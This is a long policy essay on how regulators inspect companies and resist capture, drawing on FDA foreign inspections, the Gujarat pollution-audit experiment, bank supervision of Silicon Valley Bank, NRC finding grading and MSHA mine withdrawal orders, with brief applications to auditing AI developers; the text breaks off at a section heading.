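The FDA has sometimes given foreign factories as much as 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

Foreign inspections have become much more important as production has moved abroad. Woodcock (2019) told Congress in *Securing the U.S. Drug Supply Chain* that, by August 2019, only 28% of the factories making active ingredients for the American market were in the United States. Until 2012 the law required the FDA to inspect American factories every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones. In July 2016 the agency's list included 965 foreign factories it had never inspected. Over about the next three years it inspected 495 of them and removed 359 from the list, mostly because they had closed, did not supply the United States or had registered by mistake.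 Another 52 refused to let inspectors in, even though the law treats drugs from such factories as adulterated.

Advance notice makes foreign inspections easier to organize, but it also gives a company time to clean the factory, destroy records or coach employees. PharmaKinetics and Bolar needed only a few days to swap the capsules in 1989. A company whose false data are spread across several sets of old records benefits less from notice, because it would have to change all of them without creating new contradictions. But it could still delete the most damaging records.

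The FDA began a pilot program of unannounced visits in India in 2014. In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), a book about fraud in the generic drug industry, the journalist Katherine Eban reported that the share of inspections ending in the agency's most serious classification rose by almost 60% under the program. This suggests that announced visits had been missing many serious problems. But the comparison was not controlled, and the FDA may have sent its best inspectors or chosen factories it already suspected.

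The FDA paused the pilot in 2015 and restarted it in 2021 with money from Congress. *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that Congress asked for visits in both India and China and later expanded the program. For at least five years, the agency went without a method that had seemed to be finding more serious violations.

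In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign factories that produce food, essential medicines and other medical products. The agency's commissioner called the old arrangement a "double standard" that favored foreign companies. The FDA still gives notice of some visits. Under the manual that took effect in August 2026, it aims to give a factory at least 60 days' notice if inspectors need to watch a new drug being made before approval, so that the factory can schedule production.

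Unannounced visits also do little to shorten the gaps between inspections. From late 2011 to mid-2019, the median time between visits to a high-risk drug factory was 2.1 years, wherever the factory was. A company that began falsifying tests the day after an inspection could expect to continue for about two years before the next one, unless an employee contacted the FDA first.

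## Whether inspectors who stay close remain independent and willing to act

A regulator could close the two-year gap between drug inspections by stationing an inspector at the factory. That inspector would come to know the factory well, but would also eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, rely on them for explanations and perhaps hope for a job there one day. These ties could lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its staff serve or adopt the interests of the firms they oversee.

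### Why an inspector might go easy on a company

Material capture works through money. An inspector may want a job at the company later, or a private auditor may want the company to hire them again next year.

Cultural capture can happen without any reward to the inspector. The law professor James Kwak, who described it after the 2008 financial crisis, argued that regulators pick up the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. An inspector who comes to share the company's outlook may sincerely believe a problem is minor.

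An inspector with no loyalty to a company may still defer to its engineers because the engineers know more, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did over the boric acid. A ban on inspectors taking jobs with the plant's owner would not have prevented this.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on material capture comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Under a 1996 court order, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported it to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping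 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. For two years, they randomly placed about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
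- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% did, according to a summary of the research by Duflo and colleagues. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

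Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that weren't paying them. The same firms could do honest work, so the false reports were mostly due to the incentives.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argued that the changes depend on one another. For example, if nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can pocket the higher fee. The experiment also involved pollution measurements, which a second team can easily repeat. Tests of an AI model could be repeated too, if the developer kept the right checkpoint. An inspector's judgment that a company's managers take warnings seriously would be harder to recheck.

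The AI audits that Illinois now requires resemble Gujarat's old system, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

### What studies of bank examiners have found

Government examiners don't depend on a bank for their next contract, but they can still be lenient. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how two regulators judge the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks failed at higher rates in states where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners.

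The researchers found no evidence that examiners' hopes of a job in banking explained the difference. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. That looks more like cultural capture than material capture, although a state official who worries about local businesses may be doing what the state's voters want.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public résumés to trace the careers of bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly hired regulators to reward leniency. Banks may want people who understand strict rules, which would give an ambitious examiner a reason to be tough.

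Patent examiners behave differently from bank examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other firms they might have hoped to join. One possible reason is that a patent examiner has a lot of personal control over each application, while several people have to approve a bank's rating.

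### The New York Fed

After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised the largest banks. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on bankregblog, repeats the Federal Reserve's later summary of his 2009 report, which described supervisors who avoided risks, deferred to others and looked for consensus. Beim relied on interviews with staff, which are good evidence of how they saw their workplace but can't show how often deference changed a decision.

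In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors pressed her to change it. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She sued, and in 2014 journalists published excerpts from about 46 hours of conversations she had secretly recorded. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her because of her findings. A judge ruled that the whistleblower law she relied on did not cover her claim, so the court never decided whose account was right.

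### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, while its supervisors were still drafting an agreement requiring it to fix problems they had known about for more than a year.

The bank mainly served technology companies and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, and it invested much of the new money in long-term securities. These lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, so the bank would have to sell them at a loss if many customers wanted their money back. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*), which gave customers a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

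In 2021, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began replacing the team of about 8 people who supervised SVB with a dedicated team of 20, because SVB had grown so much. The earlier team had given SVB the highest possible rating for liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals. Within months, the new team found basic weaknesses in how SVB managed liquidity.

| Date | Event | Days before the bank failed |
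|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity | 493 |
| May 31, 2022 | Three urgent findings on the board, internal audit and risk management | 283 |
| July 21, 2022 | Supervisors tell the board that they are downgrading the bank | 232 |
| November 15, 2022 | First finding on interest rate risk | 115 |
| December 1, 2022 | The team sends senior officials a memo about the bank's exposure to a recession | 99 |
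| February 14, 2023 | Staff name SVB in a briefing to the Federal Reserve Board | 24 |
| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities | 2 |
| March 9, 2023 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion | 1 |

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. Supervisors had marked 12 of them as needing immediate attention, and one of those had been open since June 2020.

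The team was less well informed than the number of findings suggests. Of the 31 findings the Federal Reserve listed, 15 concern computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only seven deal directly with liquidity or interest rates. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that the supervisors had been assertive about procedures rather than the risks that sank the bank. In 2020 and 2021, examiners noticed weaknesses in how SVB managed interest rate risk, but they issued no finding on it until November 2022.

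Still, the December memo nearly predicted what happened. It called liquidity the bank's greatest exposure in a recession, noted that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, and said further withdrawals could force the bank to sell securities at a loss.

### Why the findings did not force a change

Supervisors use a finding to tell a bank to fix something. To apply more pressure, they can lower the bank's rating, and a low enough rating normally leads to an enforcement action. In the fall of 2021, the new team considered rating SVB's governance deficient. The team and other Federal Reserve staff decided they didn't yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They postponed the ratings until the following summer.

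The next step was a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which the bank would promise to fix specific problems. The Federal Reserve found that supervisors spent more than seven months on it. The San Francisco staff, the Board's supervisors and lawyers in Washington, and California's bank regulator all helped draft it. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them anything to add.

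Staff told the reviewers they had felt growing pressure to reduce the burden on banks and collect more proof before acting. No written policy required this. In 2021, staff told SVB to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

In at least one decision, SVB's supervisors seem to have deferred to the bank. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. This violated a federal regulation, and the reviewers thought it should have led to an urgent finding. But both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational".

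The supervisors had 493 days to force a change, counting only from the first liquidity findings, but almost no time once the run began. SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, which would have brought withdrawals over two days to about 85% of its deposits. Waiting also made any remedy more expensive. In late 2021, before interest rates rose, the bank could probably have moved into shorter-term securities at little cost. A year later, selling its long-term securities would have caused the kind of loss that frightened its customers in March.

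### Was this capture?

The 2023 review of the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank found no unethical behavior by supervisors. The reviewers had not supervised the bank, but they worked for the Federal Reserve and had less than seven weeks to do the review, according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023).

The Federal Reserve later hired the consulting firm Starling to look again. Michelle Bowman, who heads the agency's supervision, presented the preliminary results in September 2026. Starling concluded that staff knew or should have known about the vulnerabilities by March 2022, and that examiners thought it safer for themselves to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Unlike the 2023 review, Starling did not blame the looser rules that followed a 2018 law. Bowman also said Starling cleared Randal Quarles, who led supervision until October 2021.

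These last two conclusions deserve some caution. The Federal Reserve has not released the full report, and Quarles had previously done work for Starling, according to *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) pointed out that the 2023 review found that his effort to change the culture of supervision had an effect. Even after he left, staff could have kept the habits they had learned under him.

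On either account, many of the supervisors seem to have worried more about their own agency's reaction than about pleasing SVB. Stricter rules about future jobs would not have fixed that. The Federal Reserve now requires examination teams to tell senior supervisors directly, every month, about any matter where they were unsure whether to act. This should get doubts to senior supervisors sooner, but the December 2022 memo had already reached senior officials and the bank still failed. Bowman has also cut the agency's supervision division by about 30%.

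### How well the remedies work

**Rotation.** Nuclear inspectors must leave a plant after seven years, and bank regulators move examiners between banks. Gujarat's three-year limit did little to keep auditors honest, because new auditors also wanted plants to hire them. SVB is better evidence for rotation, because a new team noticed problems the old one had missed. But the new team took a long time to learn about the bank and was reluctant to contradict its predecessors. A regulator could reduce that reluctance by requiring each new team to rate the company from scratch.

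**Cooling-off periods.** US law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they recently examined. The research on bank regulators gives little reason to expect this to help much. The patent study suggests that job prospects can influence examiners, but also that examiners may favor a whole group of possible employers, which a ban on joining one firm would not prevent.

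The repeat measurements in Gujarat and the alternating bank examinations both suggest that a second opinion is valuable, but the second team needs to be independent of the first. Federal Reserve Board staff took part in the San Francisco supervisors' decisions about SVB and also graded their work. For 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" and credited the SVB team with "superior ability".

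Regulators can also have one team examine the same issue at several companies, which makes an unusually weak company easier to spot. The Federal Reserve had planned such a review of liquidity for 2023, but the record suggests Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors put off a stronger warning while they waited for that review.

The NRC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charge fees to the companies they oversee and pay their inspectors themselves, so an inspector's salary doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. The central fund in Gujarat works similarly. This protection weakens if companies can choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator of savings banks, was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to another regulator by changing their charter. Its largest fee payer, Washington Mutual, collapsed in 2008, and Congress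 abolished the agency two years later.

### When most of the experts work for the companies

Much of the expertise an inspector of AI companies would need is inside those companies. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the US government lacks the people to do the job and should rely on independent evaluators, who already know the companies' technology, jargon and staff. By contrast, he expects that a company's Slack chat channel would go quiet if government officials joined it. He also thinks that placing officials inside private companies would give the state too much power.

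The familiarity that Leicht values is also likely to cause cultural capture. He concedes this, but expects the problem to ease if the government makes evaluation mandatory, because evaluators would no longer need the companies' permission to work. The Gujarat results partly support him. Private auditors became much more honest once the plants could no longer choose or pay them, but the engineering colleges were also checking their work.

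SVB's supervisors could have done much more with the expertise they already had. An AI regulator would probably more often resemble the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, who lacked the expertise, because researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe.

The shortage of experts also makes capture harder to prevent. Leicht thinks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, comes closest to being able to do the whole job, and that Apollo Research, another evaluator, is some way behind. If the government rotated work among so few groups, each developer would soon see the same people again. A long cooling-off period could also discourage researchers who expect to move between evaluators and developers during their careers. Leicht accepts that the government would need some experts of its own to oversee the evaluators, a task he thinks is easier than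 overseeing the training of frontier models. Those experts could start by repeating a random sample of the evaluators' tests.

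## How long a nuclear inspector's finding takes to become enforcement

The NRC aims to decide how serious a nuclear inspector's finding is within 255 days, or a little over eight months, of the date someone identifies the problem. Some cases take more than a year. For comparison, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had spent more than seven months on an agreement they still hadn't finished when the bank failed.

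If important safety equipment stops working, the plant's license requires the company to fix it or shut the reactor down, often within hours or days, so a dangerous reactor doesn't normally keep running until enforcement is finished. The NRC decides later what the company did wrong and how much it mattered.

### From an observation to a color

The NRC inspects and grades plants through its Reactor Oversight Process, which starts with an "issue of concern", an observation that might affect safety or security. The inspector then has to show that the company failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The NRC calls such a failure a performance deficiency.

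Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the part of its inspection manual that covers grading, a performance deficiency is whatever the company did wrong to cause a breakdown, not the broken equipment itself. An example is failing to write an adequate maintenance procedure. An inspector who quickly notices a broken pump can therefore need months to establish why it broke.

The next test is whether the deficiency is more than minor. The company has to correct minor deficiencies too, but the NRC doesn't count them as findings or grade them. Any other deficiency becomes a finding, which the NRC grades by color. For most reactor equipment, the color depends on how much the deficiency raised the yearly probability of core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and starts to break down.

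| Color | Increase in the yearly probability of core damage | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

The thresholds are ten times lower for accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material early on. In areas such as security, where these probabilities don't apply, the staff use other criteria.

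The result depends on how long the equipment was out of action as well as how important it was. Suppose that a broken generator raises the yearly probability of core damage by 5 in 100,000 for as long as it stays broken. In simplified form, the calculation for a generator that was broken for 162 days is:

5/100,000 × 162/365 ≈ 2.2/100,000

That would be a yellow finding. If the generator had been broken for only 30 days, the answer would be about 0.4 in 100,000, and the finding would be white. Analysts therefore need to know when the equipment stopped being able to do its job. This is hard to determine for a backup generator, which may sit idle for weeks between tests.

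The inspector makes the first assessment. If the finding looks worse than green, managers may hold a review board to plan the remaining work. A panel of regional and headquarters staff then chooses a preliminary color, and the NRC sends the company a letter. The company can accept the result, reply in writing or argue its case at a public regulatory conference. A company that replied or attended a conference has 30 days to appeal after the NRC issues its final decision. Other companies can't appeal.

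### A cracked fuel pipe in South Carolina

The V.C. Summer plant in Jenkinsville, South Carolina, has emergency diesel generators to run its safety equipment if it loses outside power. On November 2, 2022, operators started one of them for a 24-hour test. After two and a half hours, a fuel pipe began to leak at about one drop a minute, according to a presentation by the plant's owner, Dominion Energy (2023). Three and a half hours later it was leaking 4,000 drops a minute, and the operators stopped the engine. A crack had spread more than a third of the way around the pipe.

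The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station*, the inspection report on the failure, describes a long history of similar cracks. A fuel pipe on the same generator ruptured in 2003. Workers found two more cracked pipes in 2014 and two cracked fittings within a few days in March 2020. Each time they replaced the broken parts. In 2014 the company blamed damage during earlier maintenance and decided to watch for leaks. In 2020 it put the leaks in a category that didn't require anyone to investigate the cause.

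| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2, 2022 | Generator fails its test | – | 0 |
| August 14, 2023 | NRC documents an apparent violation | 285 | 285 |
| September 13 | Panel reviews the finding | 30 | 315 |
| October 4 | NRC tells Dominion the preliminary color is yellow | 21 | 336 |
| October 10 | Dominion requests a conference | 6 | 342 |
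| November 13 | Scheduled date of the conference | 34 | 376 |
| December 21 | NRC issues a final white finding | 38 | 414 |

More than two-thirds of the 414 days passed before the NRC documented a violation. The crack in the pipe was obvious on the first day, but the violation was the company's failure to find out why its pipes kept cracking. To show this, the inspectors had to go through 19 years of maintenance records.

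Staffing problems added to the delay. According to the NRC's *Calendar Year 2023 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, there was no clear performance deficiency until January 10, 2023, and unforeseen circumstances then kept several acting senior residents from doing the necessary review. Even counting from January 10, the decision took 345 days, 90 more than the target.

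Dominion's opportunity to respond took only 40 days, from the preliminary letter to the conference, and may well have changed the outcome. Yellow findings are rare. Lochbaum, the former NRC instructor, counted seven preliminary or final yellow warnings since 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Dominion thanked the NRC for considering its additional information and said that no such leak had put a generator out of operation in the previous 40 years, according to Newsday. A leader of a watchdog group thought the problem had gone on long enough to deserve the more serious yellow finding.

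### What happens after the final decision

The NRC combines its findings with data on each plant's performance, such as how often the reactor shuts down unexpectedly. It then uses a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to oversee the plant. The table has five columns:

- **Licensee Response:** the plant gets only the baseline inspections.
- **Regulatory Response:** the NRC adds a supplemental inspection.
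- **Degraded Cornerstone:** the NRC increases its oversight further.
- **Degraded Performance:** the plant has more serious problems and gets still more oversight.
- **Unacceptable Performance:** the reactor has to shut down.

The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the first column of the Action Matrix and five, including V.C. Summer, were in the second. None were in the last three columns, so no reactor was close to being shut down under the matrix.

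A single white finding usually leads to one supplemental inspection. The NRC waits for the company to report that it is ready, then aims to finish the inspection within 180 days. It met that target for all 13 supplemental inspections in 2023.

In early 2026 the commissioners made it harder for white findings to lead to closer oversight. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, describes two changes. White findings no longer count in the Action Matrix if the company discovered the problem itself, although the NRC will still inspect the repair. Several white findings together also no longer move a plant into the matrix's third column. The first change gives companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, but the second means that a plant with several white findings may get no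 more scrutiny than a plant with one.

### The NRC's record against its target

In 2023 the NRC made 17 final decisions on findings that had initially looked worse than green, and three of them took longer than 255 days. The late decisions involved V.C. Summer, the Columbia plant in Washington State and Browns Ferry in Alabama. The Browns Ferry decision was late mainly because the company was slow to provide evidence that NRC staff had requested early on.

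The NRC rated itself yellow for timeliness every year from 2020 to 2023. Timeliness was not among the five measures that fell short in the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026). But these ratings are a poor guide to whether the agency is getting faster. The NRC rated itself yellow in 2023 for completing 14 of 17 decisions on time, yet it had rated itself red for completing 15 of 17 in an earlier year, under a previous version of the measure. The NRC also has so few cases each year that one or two difficult ones can change the rating.

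### Why grading takes so long

The process is slow partly because the NRC designed it to judge a company's past performance. The company has often repaired the equipment before grading begins, so the NRC can take its time without leaving the plant in danger.

The risk calculation also takes specialist work. For V.C. Summer, an analyst had to consider a fire that cut off the normal outside power while the second generator was also unavailable. The plant might then depend on a steam-driven pump to cool the reactor, and the operators might lose control of the pump once the batteries ran down. The analyst had to estimate how likely each event was and how long the cracked pipe would have kept working.

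Finally, the company can challenge the result. This seems fair, since a worse color is public and can bring years of extra attention from inspectors. A challenge also gives the NRC information that perhaps only the company has.

The NRC has tried to speed up the process. Its staff are supposed to use the best information available instead of waiting for more. Since May 2026 they have also been able to offer the company a "choice call" before sending a preliminary letter, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A company with nothing to add can go straight to the final decision. The call would have made little difference at V.C. Summer, where Dominion contested the finding's color and most of the delay came earlier.

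### How a reactor stops within hours

Resident inspectors cannot personally order a reactor to shut down, but inspectors in some other industries can stop work on the spot. A resident who notices a serious problem tells the plant's managers and phones a supervisor at the regional office. NRC specialists can question the company the same day.

The plant's technical specifications, which are part of its license, usually determine what happens next. They list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running, and how long the company has to repair each item before it must shut the reactor down. The limit for one emergency generator is often three days, although some plants are allowed up to 14. If the specifications provide no other remedy for the plant's condition, the standard version for Westinghouse reactors gives the operators one hour to begin preparing for a shutdown. They must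 stop the nuclear reaction within seven hours and finish cooling the reactor down within 37.

This works quickly because the company and the NRC agreed on the limits in advance. The operators only have to decide whether the equipment can do its job, without anyone having to calculate a probability of core damage or prove that the company was at fault, so the decision adds very little to the halt delay. At V.C. Summer, operators stopped the leaking engine the same day and treated the generator as inoperable until workers repaired it.

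If a company won't act, the NRC can issue an order that takes effect immediately. More often, it negotiates a letter in which the company promises to keep the reactor shut down until it has fixed the problem. The NRC can also let a plant run briefly past a deadline if shutting down would bring no safety benefit.

The technical specifications help only if someone recognizes that the plant has crossed a limit. While the reactor's lid was corroding at Davis-Besse, unexplained leakage was well below the limit of one gallon a minute. The specifications also prohibited any leak through the metal wall of the reactor's cooling system, but nobody knew Davis-Besse had one, so the operators kept the reactor running.

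Fixing equipment quickly can also hide the reason it keeps failing. Workers at V.C. Summer promptly replaced every cracked pipe they found, but pipes kept cracking. The slower grading process forced the company to explain why, though only after a generator had failed.

In June 2026 the NRC issued the plant another white finding because Dominion had neglected maintenance on part of the steam-driven emergency pump since 2017, according to NukeWorker's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*. The earlier finding had not revealed this problem.

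### How the 2026 screening rules treat small problems

On May 18, 2026, the NRC changed the test for whether a deficiency is more than minor. Inspectors used to ask, for example, whether someone could reasonably view the problem as a precursor to a significant event, or whether it could lead to a more serious safety concern. Now they generally need to show that it had an actual impact.

For example, a mistake that causes an unplanned shutdown is more than minor, but one that might make a shutdown more likely is usually minor. A deficiency in emergency equipment is more than minor if it made the equipment inoperable. It is minor if the equipment lost some safety margin but could still work without repairs or other special measures.

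The NRC's staff had good reasons to want a clearer test, because its regional offices had documented very different numbers of green findings, with the gap peaking in 2013. The agency gave its inspectors extra guidance and training in 2015. Over the next five years, green findings that inspectors identified themselves fell much more steeply than those revealed by equipment failures. King acknowledged that the number of inspector-identified findings depends more on how inspectors interpret the test. Some of the decline may therefore have come from changes in what inspectors wrote down rather than from better-run plants.

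The old test also gave the public confusing information, because a calculation error that did not affect a pump and a mistake that disabled it could both be green findings.

But the NRC's *Summary of the Staff’s Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* warns that strict criteria could make it harder to document early signs of trouble, such as repeated failures and losses of safety margin. It also describes how a company might quickly restore equipment without dealing with the underlying cause, which is what happened at V.C. Summer. At least one employee formally objected to the new screening process, but the NRC has not published the objection.

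If an inspector had questioned Dominion's handling of the cracked fittings in 2020, and the generator could still have worked, the new criteria would probably have made the deficiency minor. Dominion would still have had to correct any violation, but the NRC would not normally have described it in a public report. A later inspector would then have had less information about the earlier problem when the next pipe cracked.

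The staff added two safeguards. Inspectors can list important corrective action documents at the end of their reports, with a short description of each problem, so that later inspectors can check whether the company fixed it. They can also ask to treat a problem as more than minor if it is new, keeps recurring without an effective fix, or involves a large loss of safety margin. The cracks at V.C. Summer might have qualified as a recurring problem, but the inspector would have had to take the case to a review board and get approval from a division director at headquarters.

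That is a lot of effort for a problem that may turn out to be trivial, so inspectors who are short of time may not bother. They are also allowed to stop investigating if it would take significant work to establish whether a company broke a rule and the problem would at most be of very low significance. In 2025 the NRC extended this option to more kinds of disputes, including those about a plant's original design.

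Fewer green findings will also make patterns harder to spot. The NRC looks for common causes behind a plant's findings, such as a habit of not investigating problems properly, and uses them to judge how seriously the company takes safety. With fewer findings to compare, the staff expect to have to revise the thresholds for this work.

The NRC has since applied similar reasoning to certain more serious findings. Its rules for workers' radiation exposure used to treat a substantial potential for overexposure as grounds for a finding worse than green. Under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026), issued in August, that potential now shows only that a deficiency is more than minor.

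## Inspectors who can stop work on the spot

Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, can order people out of an area of a mine when they find imminent danger. They don't need to ask a supervisor or a court. Under this withdrawal order, people must stay out until an inspector confirms that the danger has gone. Reporting the problem and deciding what to do took months in the nuclear and banking cases, but here both steps take only as long as the inspector needs to write the order.

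### The Mine Act's orders

The U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* gives mine inspectors five main ways to stop work:

| Order | What the inspector must find | What stops, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, section 107(a) | A danger that is about to cause death or serious harm | Everyone leaves the dangerous area at once |
| Failure to correct, 104(b) | The company missed the deadline for fixing a violation and should not get more time | Everyone leaves the affected area immediately |
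| Unwarrantable failure, 104(d) | A second violation due to serious neglect within 90 days | Everyone leaves the affected area as soon as the inspector issues the order |
| Untrained miner, 104(g) | A miner has not had the required safety training | That miner leaves the mine immediately |
| Control after an accident, 103(k) | An accident has happened | Whatever the inspector thinks safety requires, from the moment of the order |

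People whom the company needs to fix the problem can stay in the area, so an order stops production without stopping the repair.

An inspector can issue an imminent danger order even if the company has broken no rule, but the threat has to be close. In 1991 the mine safety commission, the FMSHRC, vacated an order against Utah Power & Light over poor visibility. A summary by the legal information service Ezel says a serious hazard that might hurt someone in the future was not enough. Ezel reports that the commission also ruled that year against an inspector who had measured methane above 1.5% in a Colorado coal mine, partly because the gas had not reached an explosive level.

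The first unwarrantable failure leads only to a citation, and the violation must be one that could contribute significantly to a hazard. If an inspector finds another unwarrantable failure within 90 days, the company gets a withdrawal order. After that, each similar violation brings a new order until an inspection of the mine finds none. These stops can be short. According to the FMSHRC, an inspector saw footprints under an unsupported roof in February 1986 and issued an order that ended about an hour later.

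A similar chain applies to mines with a pattern of serious violations. Once MSHA gives the company written notice of the pattern, further serious violations lead to withdrawal orders until an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations. One plant in Louisiana received such a notice in July 2023, and MSHA later counted 106 withdrawal orders against it.

The broadest power is control of a mine after an accident. The mining company needs an inspector's approval for its plan to return the affected area to normal. MSHA used this power against M-Class Mining in February 2018 after local police passed on a doctor's report that a miner had carbon monoxide poisoning, according to the FMSHRC. Equipment World's *Section 103(k) Shutdowns* complained that MSHA was using the power to shut entire mines indefinitely, even where an event had affected only one area.

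An inspector can't physically force a company to obey an order. If the company ignores one, the inspector issues another citation, and MSHA can ask a federal court for an injunction.

### Contesting an order

The company must obey an order even while contesting it. It generally has 30 days to contest an order before the FMSHRC, a commission independent of MSHA. The rules are strictest for imminent-danger orders. The commission has to speed up the case, but under the U.S. Code neither it nor the courts can suspend the order in the meantime. The commission can temporarily suspend the three kinds of section 104 order in the table, but only after a hearing and if the company will probably win and the suspension would not make miners less safe. Companies can also contest accident orders, and a federal appeals court has held that the commission can modify them.

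Urgent cases can move quickly. On May 22, 2012, an inspector issued an imminent danger order to Mill Branch Coal. According to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), the company contested the order two days later, and a judge heard the case on an expedited basis and upheld the order.

Other cases take much longer. FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Peabody Southeast Mining, LLC* (2026), issued in August, decided an appeal over two orders from cases filed in 2023. GAO's *Mine Safety* (2025) found that the commission was taking longer to process cases and had no plan to replace retiring judges. The report attributed these problems to years of disengaged leadership. The commission ended fiscal 2025 with 1,151 cases pending at the trial level, according to FMSHRC's *Performance and Accountability Report (PAR) Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). A company can usually resume work by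 fixing the problem, so many of these disputes are about penalties and the company's record.

### How often inspectors use these powers

In fiscal 2025 mine inspectors issued 87,372 citations and orders. MSHA classes 1,777 actions that year as "elevated enforcement", down from 2,079 the year before and 6,037 in fiscal 2010. The agency's table doesn't define the term or separate the types of order, so it gives only a rough idea of how often inspectors stopped work. Coal mining has shrunk and mines have become safer, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean inspectors have become more reluctant to stop work.

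There is no good figure for how many withdrawal orders fail. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* omits imminent danger orders that the agency or the commission later vacated. The nearest estimate comes from an audit of about 736,000 citations and orders from 2013 to 2019, which Brian Hendrix, a lawyer who writes for the coal industry, summarized. MSHA had vacated 12,278 of them:

12,278 / 736,000 ≈ 1.7%

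Most of these were ordinary citations. Companies have more reason to fight an order that stops production, so the rate for withdrawal orders could be higher. The figure also leaves out cases where a company got a violation downgraded. In 2009 companies contested 27% of cases, up from 6% in 2005, and most of them disputed how serious the violation was, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA*.

*MSHA Can Improve How Violations Are Issued, Terminated, Modified, and Vacated* (2021), the audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, also found that inspectors had checked more than 215,000 repairs only after the deadline. MSHA replied that a late check did not mean miners were in danger, because a company could already have made the repair or closed off the area. That objection is reasonable, but an inspector can issue an order for failure to correct a violation only after going back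 to look, so late checks weaken that power. The inspector general was still criticizing MSHA for late checks in a report that AIHA (2026) described in February.

### Upper Big Branch

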